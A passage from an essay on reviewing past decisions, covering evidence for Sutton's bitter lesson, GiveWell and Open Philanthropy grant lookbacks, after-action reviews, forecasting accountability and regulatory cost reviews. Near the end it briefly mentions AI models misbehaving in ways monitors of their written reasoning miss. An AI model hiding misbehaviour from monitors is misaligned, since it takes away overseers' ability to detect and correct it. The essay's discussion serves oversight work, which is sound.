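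Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find where efficiency gains come from. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed well-known improvements from a small model, it could account for less than a tenfold gain. The team then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

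The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and the team estimated by extrapolation that switching to it gave about a 350-fold gain at 2023 levels of computation. Balancing model size and training data better gave another 3.7-fold gain. The two changes together account for 88 percent (on a logarithmic scale) of the 3,360-fold gain the team could explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic because it extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

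If the extrapolation is roughly right, it supports Sutton's claim that the most valuable ideas improve with scale. It also makes his advice harder to follow, because a researcher with a small computer would have seen the Transformer as one useful improvement among several. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than the alternatives at small scales and better at large ones, and a laboratory that tests ideas at small scale would discard them.

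None of these studies tests the bitter lesson directly, because every model in them is a general learning system and none is compared with a knowledge-based one. Better algorithms aren't evidence for building in human knowledge either, since the Transformer is as general as the network it replaced. The most relevant evidence may be about data. Epoch's essay suggests that most of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better training data, on which leading AI companies spend billions of dollars. Some of that money pays people to write, check and select examples, and Brooks said the human knowledge had moved into this work.

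### Twenty years of computer vision papers

*Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) randomly sampled about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, between 2005 and 2024, which avoids choosing only famous successes. Three language models scored each paper from 0 to 10, based on its title and abstract, on five aspects of the lesson, such as whether its method learns from data and whether it improves with more computation.

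Scores for learning and for scaling rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020. Papers with higher total scores tended to earn more citations, and the link was statistically significant in 12 of the 20 years. In 2015, each extra point on the 50-point scale was associated with about 15 percent more citations, and the scores explained 17 percent of the variation, but in 2021 there was no link.

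The study is good evidence that the field changed direction, but weak evidence that the new direction was better. Papers on a fashionable method get more citations because more people are working on it. The language models may also have shown hindsight bias, because they were trained on text written after deep learning became dominant. No human experts checked the scores.

The scores for search stayed flat, which seems to contradict half of Sutton's claim, but the language models probably didn't apply the definition of search consistently. Their instructions counted gradient descent, which trains almost every neural network, as search, so the scores should have risen along with deep learning.

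### Whether language models confirm the lesson

Many people in AI treat large language models as the best example of the bitter lesson, because companies improved them by training bigger networks on more text. Sutton disagrees in part. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn to imitate what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the lesson.

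Sutton argues that a system needs a goal and a way to find out whether its actions worked. A language model learns to predict what a person would say next, which doesn't teach it to predict what will happen in the world. Its weights don't change after release, however many conversations it has. He also thinks the supply of human text will run out, while experience won't.

Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point because it already knows enough to get some answers right, which lets developers train it by trial and error. He cited models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after such training. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to calculation than to learning how the physical world behaves. He accepted that starting from human knowledge needn't be harmful, but said it had turned out badly in every earlier case because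 people became locked into it.

AlphaGo is a partial exception to that history. Its training started with human games, and that did not stop it from becoming the strongest Go player in the world. AlphaZero's later success shows that the human games were unnecessary, not that they held AlphaGo back, and they may still have been the quickest route to a program that strong in 2016.

By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They had scaled enormously, he said, but would eventually reach the limits of human text. In the Sequoia interview he also called synthetic data, which developers generate by computer to supplement human text, "a big mistake". His co-founder Khurram Javed argued that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies had got good results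 by training their systems mainly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulators.

Sutton has acted on his forecast. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left the company Keen to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the figure Brooks had used for the brain. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) describes a talk Sutton gave days later, in which he said that he could not yet build his proposed design and that human-level general AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

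Language models have so far done far better than one would expect of a dead end, which is how Patel summed up Sutton's view of them. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the three highest scores Epoch reported on its index of AI capabilities in September 2026, and all three grew out of language models. Nobody has built a system that learns only from its own experience and can compete with them across a similar range of work. That counts against any claim that imitating human text was a bad place to start, but it doesn't refute Sutton's forecast, which is compatible with language models leading for years before something replaces them.

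Progress since 2024 is also hard to credit to one side. Developers now train language models first on human text and then by reinforcement learning, the approach Sutton helped to create. If these systems keep improving, Patel can credit the text and Sutton the reinforcement learning. If something else replaces them, Sutton can say that human knowledge limited them, while people who attribute language models' success to scale can again credit more computation. The result can support the bitter lesson only if its supporters say beforehand which parts of a system count as human knowledge.

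### What would count against the lesson

Sutton's description could prove false when tested on a fair sample of past problems. A historian could list all the tasks that AI researchers worked on in 1990, classify the competing methods as general or knowledge-based without looking at how they turned out, and check which ones led after computation had grown a thousandfold. If knowledge-based methods still led on a third of the tasks, general methods would have won more often than not, but Sutton's four cases would be a selection of the best examples. If knowledge-based methods led on most tasks, the description would be false.

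The most useful test of the forecast would compare systems that start from human text with systems that learn only from experience, using the same total computation. Researchers could run it at several scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did with LSTMs and Transformers. If the systems that start from text kept or widened their lead with each increase in scale, that would be evidence against Sutton, while a shrinking lead would support him even if language models were still ahead. The forecast also assumes that computation keeps growing. If growth stopped in 2030, Sutton's explanation predicts that expert knowledge would become valuable again.

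A funder could test the advice within a few years by randomly assigning 40 teams either to add expert knowledge to a system or to make it more general, and then running all the systems with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much computation. If the knowledge-based systems were still ahead at 1,000 times, the advice would be wrong for those problems over any period most researchers could plan for. If they lost their lead only at that point, whether to follow the advice would depend on how soon a researcher could get that much computation. Computation for notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year, so a leading company would have 1,000 times as much in about five years. A university department that relied on Moore's law would need 20 years, and for most of that time it would do better with the expert knowledge.

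## Funders' reviews of their own past grants

Few funders will run an experiment like that before choosing what to support, but they can more easily write down what they expect from a grant and later check what happened. GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, has begun to publish such reviews, called lookbacks. Two or three years after making a grant, its staff talk to the charity, study data from the programme and update their research. They then re-estimate the grant's cost-effectiveness and compare the result with their original estimate.

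### GiveWell's first two lookbacks

GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* covers two grants for children's health in Nigeria. One gave $17 million to New Incentives, which pays caregivers small sums to bring children for routine vaccinations. GiveWell had expected the grant to prevent about 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of the expected $40. It attributes the saving to economies of scale, the charity's own efforts and a fall in the Nigerian currency, but hasn't worked out how much each contributed. Knowing the split would help in judging GiveWell, because a good researcher might have foreseen the economies of scale, while the fall in the currency was mostly luck.

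The other grant, of $7.5 million, helped Helen Keller Intl expand vitamin A campaigns into five more states. GiveWell cut its estimate of the deaths prevented by the first two years of spending from 2,200 to 450, even though the charity delivered about as many supplements as planned. GiveWell had assumed that 25 percent of children were deficient in vitamin A and that only 5 percent would get supplements without the charity's help. It now estimates that 10 to 18 percent in those states are deficient and that about 45 percent would get supplements anyway. If a campaign reaches all 100 children in a village, 95 of them would otherwise have gone without under the old assumption, but only 55 under the new one, so this change alone removes about two-fifths of the benefit.

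In both reviews, GiveWell updated the inputs to a model rather than counting deaths. The model's estimate of how vaccines or vitamins affect survival still comes from earlier trials.

A review can also contain mistakes. GiveWell published these results on 9 July 2025 and found an error in the New Incentives figures 12 days later. It had estimated that its total funding for the charity, about $120 million, had prevented or would prevent about 27,000 deaths, and it raised this to about 45,000. It also decided that counting money the charity hadn't yet spent was misleading, and limited the comparison to the first $17 million. The correction multiplied the estimate by about 1.7, nearly as much as the factor of 1.8 by which the first grant had exceeded expectations.

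### Chlorine dispensers that few people used

In January 2022, GiveWell recommended a grant of about $65 million for a programme run by the charity Evidence Action in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. The charity installs chlorine dispensers beside rural water points, and people turn a valve to add a dose to their bucket. According to GiveWell's *Lookback*, published in September 2025, Evidence Action was running slightly more dispensers than planned by the end of 2023 and had spent 8 percent less than expected. The charity's own monitoring suggested that 5.1 million people a year were drinking the treated water, compared with GiveWell's forecast of 4.7 million.

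The monitoring had greatly overstated the number of users. Researchers on a separate study in some of the same Kenyan villages had found chlorine in far fewer people's water. GiveWell provisionally lowered its estimate to 3.7 million users and paid for independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, these put the number of users at roughly 2 million instead of 5 million. GiveWell decided not to renew its funding in the two countries. It had already stopped funding the work in Kenya, mainly because it had raised its standard for cost-effectiveness.

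Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* blames the charity's biased monitoring data on a lack of independence. The charity's own staff tested the water, and the volunteers who promoted the dispensers listed the households that used each water point. The resulting samples left out many people who had stopped using chlorine or never started. Supervisors phoned some households again and looked for odd patterns in the data, but these checks couldn't detect a biased sample. Evidence Action is now closing the programme in Malawi and cutting it to 55 percent of its former reach in Uganda.

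GiveWell reviewed its own grant throughout, but its verdict became much harsher after someone else collected the data, so in this case independent data mattered more than an independent reviewer.

When GiveWell made the grant, it also recorded 13 forecasts with probabilities. Seven (54 percent) came true, while GiveWell's average confidence was 65 percent. If the forecasts were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see seven or fewer come true about 28 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of overconfidence.

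Some of the forecasts were also poor tests. GiveWell gave a 70 percent chance that usage rates in new areas would be within 10 percent of those in existing areas. It counted this as correct because the charity's figures matched, though both sets of figures were probably too high. GiveWell also gave a 60 percent chance that its own best estimate of cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but it couldn't score this forecast on time because it hadn't updated the estimate (GiveWell 2024).

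GiveWell still thinks it was right to approve the grant, given what it knew in 2022, though it could have paid for independent checks sooner. In the lookback, its staff concluded that, knowing what they know now, they probably wouldn't make the grant again at its full size. One reason, unrelated to the programme, was that GiveWell had ended up with less money, relative to its opportunities, than it had expected. The staff's conclusion is useful for planning the next grant, but judging the 2022 decision by it would be hindsight bias.

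### Why these grants are easier to review

Each programme GiveWell funds does the same thing for many people, and most of the benefits arrive within a few years. If a programme is failing, a surveyor can usually detect it by measuring something that earlier trials have linked to survival, such as chlorine in a bucket, though that link can be imprecise. GiveWell's range for the dispensers' effect on deaths among children under five was 3 to 10 percent, which covered only the middle half of the possibilities it considered, and the lookback did not narrow that range.

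GiveWell came closer to measuring the final result with a 2023 grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Provinces had received nets at different times, so its staff compared children born just before a local campaign with those born just after. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reports their estimate that the nets reduced child deaths by about 25 percent, close to what they had expected.

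The same discussion covered a harder case in Tanzania, where GiveWell had paid the organisation Results for Development to advise the government on treating pneumonia. The share of health facilities with the antibiotic amoxicillin in stock rose from about 50 percent in 2017 to 90 percent in 2022. But the government had wanted this anyway and had asked for help. Stocks of several other medicines also rose, though more slowly, which suggests the advice made some difference. GiveWell knows quite precisely what happened in Tanzania but still can't say with confidence how much its funding contributed.

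### Open Philanthropy's lighter reviews

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, seeks rare, large successes, and most of its work is more like the Tanzanian grant than the dispensers. It at first expected to publish an in-depth review of each grant, but changed its mind. Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that when a grant with a 50 percent chance of success fails, this needn't change anyone's view of how to give, and that many grantees in policy work do roughly what they promised without clearly succeeding or failing. Staff instead phone grantees about every six months and score their own earlier predictions when a grant comes up for renewal.

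Even Davis's clearer examples are open to dispute. One grantee aimed to find seasonal farm work in the United States for 150 Haitians in 2016 and found it for 58, so Open Philanthropy didn't renew the grant. Two of the farms then obtained 59 more visas for Haitian workers, and Davis conceded that the funder might have stopped too early. Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million to campaigns that helped get more than 200 American companies to pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens. Some companies had made pledges before the money arrived, and Davis thought much or all of the later success might have been inevitable.

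In 2019, Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* compared the funder's American policy and science grants with GiveWell's recommended charities. It assumed that a dollar is worth about 100 times as much to a very poor household as to an average American, and that GiveWell's best charities do 5 to 15 times as much good as giving such households cash. A grant that matched those charities would therefore produce benefits worth roughly 1,000 times its cost. Of the 33 large grants for which staff had made a rough calculation, all reached 100 times their cost, but only eight reached 1,000 times.

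Staff had made these estimates before the grants, usually for projects they already wanted to fund, so the comparison can't show which grants worked. Open Philanthropy thought the estimates were probably too optimistic, which makes the low number more significant. But the average for the 33 grants, weighted by size, was slightly above 1,000. One grant, for the gene-drive research on malaria, accounted for more than half the money in the top eight, so the result may depend heavily on a project that hasn't yet saved any lives. Open Philanthropy planned no rapid change of direction, but began hiring researchers to look for better causes.

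Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes how staff now estimate what a grantee has achieved before deciding on a new grant. They calculated that one group's campaigns had affected 34 million chickens, then reduced this to 5.4 million after sharing the credit with other groups and allowing for the work of making companies keep their promises. They also revisited a grant for testing a cholesterol drug against tuberculosis, more than a year after making it. They lowered their estimate of the original chance of success from 40 percent to 30 percent, but decided that the grant would bring the treatment forward by three years instead of one. Together, these changes multiply the estimated benefit by 2.25. The trials will show whether the drug works, but the increase came from the estimate of time saved, which can't be checked because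 nobody will observe when the treatment would have arrived without the grant.

None of these three publications evaluates Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, and the 2019 comparison covered only work meant to help people alive today. Davis suggested measuring some grants by how many percentage points they reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over 50 years. Nobody can observe such a change, even afterwards, so a review of AI safety grants would have to rely on proxies, such as whether other researchers used the work.

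### An outsider's review of speculative grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 28 grants from two rounds of a fund that makes many small, speculative grants, including some for AI safety. He reviewed them at least two years after the fund had made them, and excluded five because of possible conflicts of interest. Of the other 23, worth about $804,000, he rated six more successful than expected, five as successful as expected, three less successful than hoped and three unsuccessful. He found very little information about the remaining six, which had received 36 percent of the money. At least 48 percent of the 23 grants therefore met or exceeded expectations, and the figure would be 74 percent if all six unknown grants succeeded.

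Sempere deliberately kept the review quick and relied mostly on web searches. He first took a lack of search results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he learned that the grantees had done unpublished or hard-to-find work. His positive ratings also depended on proxies. The fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and his average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends on whether viewers become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way.

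He thought the mixed results might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. They could equally mean that it had chosen badly among easier projects. A grant can also beat modest expectations without being a hit, and 23 grants are far too few to estimate a hit rate.

### The Gates Foundation's teaching programme

A large programme can justify a much more thorough outside review. The Gates Foundation gave $237 million towards a $597 million initiative to improve teaching in three American school districts and four groups of charter schools between 2009 and 2016. The schools rated their teachers using classroom observations and pupils' progress, and were supposed to use the ratings in decisions about hiring, training, pay and dismissal. The foundation asked the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research to evaluate the results.

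Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* that the initiative had failed to achieve its goals for pupils. With minor exceptions, test scores and graduation rates were not dramatically better than at similar schools outside the initiative. Most sites ended up rating only 1 or 2 percent of their teachers ineffective. However, three of the four states had introduced their own teacher evaluations at the same time, so the comparison schools were trying some of the same ideas. The comparison could therefore hide a benefit or harm that both groups shared.

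Greene (2018), in *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*, argued that the full report's summary was too favorable, because the results across a range of outcomes were generally null to negative. The significant effects on 2014–15 test scores in the later brief were mixed, with gains in high school English at some sites and a loss in mathematics for younger pupils in the charter schools. Greene's complaint about emphasis is still reasonable, since a reader has to read 587 pages and another 196 of appendices to check the summary. Stecher and colleagues could only speculate about why the initiative failed, for example that the schools may not have carried out the plan fully or that the plan may have been wrong.

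### Which grants get reviewed, and what changes afterwards

GiveWell chose the grants for its first two lookbacks because enough time had passed, the grants were large or otherwise important, and the findings could inform upcoming decisions. These are good reasons if the aim is to learn, but the results can't show how GiveWell's grants perform on average. Open Philanthropy gives priority to publishing its most informative cases, such as unusually clear successes or lessons, so these will be overrepresented in what readers see. Suppose a funder makes 200 grants, 40 of them clearly succeed, and it publishes reviews of 10 of those and 10 others. Half of the reviews would describe clear successes, although the true rate is 20 percent. Choosing some of the grants to review at random would avoid this problem.

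Relations with grantees also affect what funders and reviewers publish. Helen Keller's staff read GiveWell's review before it came out. This helps catch mistakes, but it also lets a charity that hopes for more money argue for a gentler account. Sempere kept most of his individual ratings private, partly because a bad rating could hurt someone who had taken a worthwhile risk.

The dispenser surveys clearly changed a decision, but it is less clear that the Helen Keller lookback did. The charity had left two of the five states because of estimates GiveWell made in 2022. According to GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)*, GiveWell renewed funding for Adamawa and Taraba in December 2024. These were the only two of the five states that it later judged worth funding in the lookback. GiveWell's routine updates to its estimates had therefore led to much of the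 change before it published the review. Schools in the Gates programme kept many of the new policies despite the disappointing results, either because they found them valuable or because the law now required them.

### Whether detailed reviews are worth the cost

The case against detailed reviews is that staff could spend the time looking for better grants. Suppose a funder is about to renew a programme for $20 million, and a $300,000 survey has a 10 percent chance of showing that the programme does only a third of the good expected. If the money could then go to something as good as the programme was expected to be, the survey is worth 0.1 × ⅔ × $20 million, or about $1.3 million. For a $50,000 grant with the same odds, a review would be worth about $3,300, which would pay for only a few days' work.

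This calculation leaves out what a funder can learn from a review about its other grants. After the dispenser surveys, GiveWell included outside surveys in all its recent grants for safe water. Reviewers can also test a funder's assumptions without waiting for a hit, as GiveWell did with the vitamin A campaigns. It now thinks it missed a chance to survey coverage in at least three states before those campaigns began. A funder of speculative research makes similar assumptions, such as that nobody else would pay for a project, and could check them by tracking what happens to the applicants it turns down.

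A large funder could also review a small random sample thoroughly and check the rest by phone. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving that year at more than $1 billion, and ten reviews at $100,000 each would cost less than 0.1 percent of that. Staff time may be scarcer than money, but AI tools now save some of it. GiveWell's staff said that they could have done the analysis of mosquito nets years earlier if they had had the capacity, and that AI tools had helped them with the statistics and with processing interviews. For the dispensers, though, the expensive part was sending independent surveyors to test the water in people's homes.

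## After-action reviews and postmortems

GiveWell waits two or three years before it looks back at a grant. Soldiers, medical teams and software engineers often review their work within days or minutes, and researchers have tested how much some of these quicker reviews help.

### How soldiers and engineers review their work

The US Army's *Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) describes the after-action review as a discussion in which soldiers discover for themselves what happened in training and how to improve. A facilitator first goes over the plan. The group then discusses four questions: what the plan was meant to achieve, what happened, why it happened, and what to change next time. Army guidelines recommend spending about half the time on the last question.

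The Army had earlier tried expert criticism. According to The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action*, an officer at its National Training Center would go through what a unit had done wrong and give it a checklist for the next mission. These critiques did not produce the results the Army wanted.

Software companies write postmortems after incidents such as outages. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its effects and causes, how engineers resolved it, and what they will do to prevent another. Teams decide beforehand which events, such as any loss of data, require a postmortem, and senior engineers check the draft.

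Google's postmortems are "blameless". The writers look for causes without accusing anyone, and assume that everybody meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The practice came from healthcare and aviation, where people who fear punishment may hide mistakes that could kill someone. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, from the US health agency AHRQ, also advises medical teams to discuss what went well and to avoid blaming individuals. At a Google staff meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his software release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He got applause and two bonuses for reversing it so quickly.

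This approach makes it easier to find out what happened, but it can't measure how well people made decisions, because the writers assume from the start that everyone chose well given what they knew. Google says postmortems have reduced its outages, but gives no comparison with teams that don't write them.

### How much reviews improve performance

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 people and teams. Reviews improved performance by an average *d* of 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The paper reports this as a 25 percent improvement, but the figure seems to describe a change in rank rather than a 25 percent higher score. With a *d* of 0.67, the average person who has had a review does better than about 75 percent of those who haven't, compared with 50 percent if reviews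 had no effect.

In 29 of the samples, researchers compared people only with their own earlier performance, so practice might explain some of the gain. The 17 samples with a separate comparison group had a similar average effect (0.72), though researchers often didn't assign people to groups at random.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an effect size (*d*) of 0.79. That measure includes attitudes and knowledge as well as performance, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies. Highly structured reviews worked better than looser ones in the military, but the two were about equally effective in healthcare.

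Most of these tasks are very different from choosing a research strategy. Of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, 40 used simulations and 28 were medical, and the average review took 18 minutes. Keiser and Arthur's analysis covered tasks such as reviving a simulated newborn, navigating on foot, running a factory's daily production and making decisions in business exercises. A medical team in a simulation learns within minutes whether its treatment worked, and can try again the same afternoon. A research organisation might change its main agenda once in five years, and when its leaders review the change, they may be unable to answer the Army's second question, "What actually happened?"

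The findings therefore support reviewing the parts of a strategy that repeat and give quick feedback, such as running experiments or releasing tools. They are much weaker evidence that an annual meeting would help leaders choose better agendas. Reviews can fail to help even when feedback is fairly clear. *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, a study of undergraduate psychology courses, found that reviews over a semester did not generally improve students' performance.

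### Successes and near misses

If a team holds reviews only when something goes wrong, it won't find out which of its successes were lucky. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested whether reviewing successes also helps people improve. They studied 98 soldiers from two companies of an elite Israeli unit during a navigation course. Each soldier memorised a route, then walked it alone without looking at a map, trying to reach about five points quickly. Afterwards, he reviewed the walk with a commander for about 15 minutes. One company discussed only failures, as usual, while the other also discussed the decisions that had gone well.

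Over three exercises, the average score rose from 46 to 76 in the company that discussed both successes and failures, and from 54 to 71 in the company that discussed only failures. The difference in improvement was barely statistically significant. Ellis and Davidi had to assign whole companies instead of individual soldiers to each type of review, and the company that improved more had started lower, so it had more room to improve.

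Interviews with ten soldiers from each company suggest how the reviews might have worked. At first, soldiers in both companies named about seven causes for a failure and about four for a success. After a week of the new reviews, soldiers in the company that discussed both successes and failures named more than seven causes for a success, while those in the other company still named four. Ellis and Davidi limit their conclusions to tasks with definite right and wrong answers. A funder could still ask why a grant succeeded, but it would have more trouble checking the explanation than a soldier who can test one on another route the next day.

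Near misses, in which luck prevents a failure, are especially easy to mistake for successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Ratings after a near miss were close to those after a success and significantly different from those after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices. They felt safer, even if they hadn't lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

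Surviving a near miss can be evidence that a danger is less likely to end in disaster than people feared, but the near miss may also show that the danger arises more often. Suppose engineers expect a part to suffer damage on 1 percent of flights and expect half of those flights to end in disaster, so they put the risk of disaster at 0.5 percent per flight. The first ten flights all return safely, but three have damage. The engineers might now expect damage on 30 percent of flights and disaster in only a fifth of those cases. That makes the risk 6 percent, twelve times their original estimate, even though every flight returned safely.

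Google's rules can cover some near misses, because its teams also write a postmortem when monitoring fails, which usually means a person found the problem instead. An AI company could do the same whenever a researcher notices misbehaviour that its monitors missed, even if no harm followed.

### Judging people on process or on results

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they decide or for how their decisions turn out. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared these approaches in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people. Forecasters answered questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They all received the same 90 minutes of training and were then randomly assigned to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on an equal mixture of the two.

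Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of the written explanations. About 11 people rated each explanation, without seeing who wrote it or what probability they gave.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored them from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A forecast of 50 percent on a question with two possible answers scores 0.5. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the group judged on process 0.330. The gap between individual forecasters was smaller, about 0.02, and came mainly from questions later in the season.

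Earlier laboratory experiments had mostly favoured judging people on process over results. Chang and colleagues note that people judged on results were more likely to stick with failing investments and thought in less complex ways. But most of those experiments lasted a single session and used tasks for which the researchers already knew the best method. When the situation changes, the established method may stop working. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish the error of following the rules too closely in such situations from the error of straying too far from them.

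Chang's forecasters had up to 137 questions with clear answers, so those judged on accuracy could learn from their mistakes. A board can't judge a choice of research agenda this way if the final result never becomes clear. It can still judge the reasoning behind the choice and score forecasts about intermediate events.

### A decision record for the interpretability team

This requires the people choosing to write down their expectations first. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a "before action review" that helps teams focus at the start of an exercise, and recommends deciding in advance what to measure. For a strategic choice, the equivalent is a dated record of the options, the reasons, the probabilities and the early signs the team expects to see.

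The table shows what Anthropic's interpretability team might have written before it shifted its focus to work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey published the reason, but the other entries, including all the probabilities, are invented for illustration.

| Part of the record | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Keep full explanation of models as the main aim; move most researchers to nearer-term safety work; divide the team equally |
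| Main reason for moving | Models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing |
| Forecast if most researchers move | 60 percent chance that by June 2028 a tool from the team finds serious misbehaviour that monitors of written reasoning missed |
| Forecast if the team keeps its old aim | 25 percent chance of the same event |
| Early sign | 70 percent chance that by June 2027 at least two safety teams use one of the new tools every week |
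| Reason to reconsider | Another group fully explains part of a model and finds a planted flaw that the new tools miss |

Researchers from outside the team would rate the record within a month, before anyone could know the result. They would judge whether the team had left out a good option, whether the evidence supported its reasons and whether its probabilities were plausible. Waiting would make judging these things harder, since students in Baron and Hershey's study let results affect their ratings even when they thought they shouldn't.

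One or two raters would not be enough. If raters agreed no better than reviewers at the Research Council of Norway, reaching a reliability of 0.77 would require averaging about 11 independent ratings.

The team's colleagues could score the forecasts in June 2027 and June 2028. On Chang's scale, the 60 percent forecast would score 0.32 if the event happened and 0.72 if it didn't. One score is weak evidence about the team's judgment, but if the team wrote five such forecasts for each of 20 decisions, its colleagues would have 100 to score.

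The case for moving depends on the 25 percent forecast, which nobody could ever score because the team would have dropped its old aim. If the true chance under the old aim was 55 percent, the move added only 5 percentage points instead of 35. A good score on the other forecasts would be some evidence that the team understands its field, but the only check on this one is the raters' judgment.

### Whether process scores reward good paperwork

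A team that knows people will rate its record has a reason to make that record persuasive. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, warn that cycles of blame over failed forecasts can encourage "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform". An agency might add forms and sign-offs that protect it from criticism without improving its forecasts.

The tournament gives this worry some support. Readers changed their own forecasts after seeing 10.6 percent of the explanations from people judged on process, compared with 8.2 percent from people judged on accuracy. When readers did change their forecasts, the explanations from both groups helped them equally, but the people judged on process made less accurate forecasts themselves. In every group, people who reported using the training guidelines more often were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest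 incentive to use them was the least accurate.

The mixed group offers a partial answer. Its individual forecasts were about as accurate as those of people judged only on accuracy, and 9.9 percent of its explanations changed readers' forecasts. A board could therefore combine the raters' scores with scores for forecasts that have resolved. It could also pay someone to check a few factual claims in each record, so that a well-written but false reason would lose the team points.

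Another option is to use the ratings only to improve later decisions, not to set pay or budgets. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research finding that ratings are less accurate when decisions about staff depend on them, and that people become defensive and share less information when they fear punishment. But a team with nothing at stake may fill in the record carelessly.

If the forecasts count, teams may choose easy ones, such as a 98 percent chance of publishing at least one paper. Outside forecasters could give their own probabilities for the same events, and the board could score the team on how much more accurate its forecasts were than theirs. A team would then gain almost nothing from predicting what everyone already expected.

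## Reviewing regulations after they take effect

Before a US government agency issues a major rule, usually one likely to affect the economy by more than $100 million a year, it has to estimate the rule's costs and benefits. Researchers can compare these forecasts with what happened years later, although they have done this for only a small share of rules.

### Forecasting a rule's costs and checking them later

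Analysts forecast the cost of a pollution rule by estimating how many plants it will affect, how much each one pollutes, and what compliance would cost. They also need a baseline, which is what firms would have done without the rule. A later reviewer can observe what firms did under the rule but still has to estimate the baseline.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives an example of how a forecast can be right about a regulation's total cost but wrong about its cost per unit of emissions removed. An agency expects each of 100 plants to cut its emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at $200,000 per plant. That is $20 million to remove 7,500 units a day, or about $2,700 per unit. If the plants were emitting only 50 units a day to begin with, they may still spend $20 million but remove just 2,500 units, at $8,000 per unit, about three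 times the forecast.

The opposite can happen when firms ignore the rule. If only half of the plants comply, the total cost falls to $10 million, while the cost per unit stays at $2,700. The rule has then done only half as much, but anyone who looked only at the total would think it had turned out cheap.

A cancelled rule sometimes shows the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. In November 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, issued a rule on strain injuries. OSHA predicted that the rule would reduce them from about 647,000 a year to 517,000 over ten years. Congress overturned the rule in March 2001, before it took effect. Injuries still fell to 435,000 by 2003, according to the *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House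 office that reviews major rules. If the rule had survived, a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the full drop of 212,000 injuries a year to it, compared with the 130,000 OSHA had predicted.

The fall in recorded injuries suggests that OSHA's baseline was too high, but it can't show what the rule would have added. OSHA also changed its rules for recording injuries in 2002, which may explain part of the fall. OMB therefore went too far in taking the fall as a strong sign that the rule would have been counterproductive.

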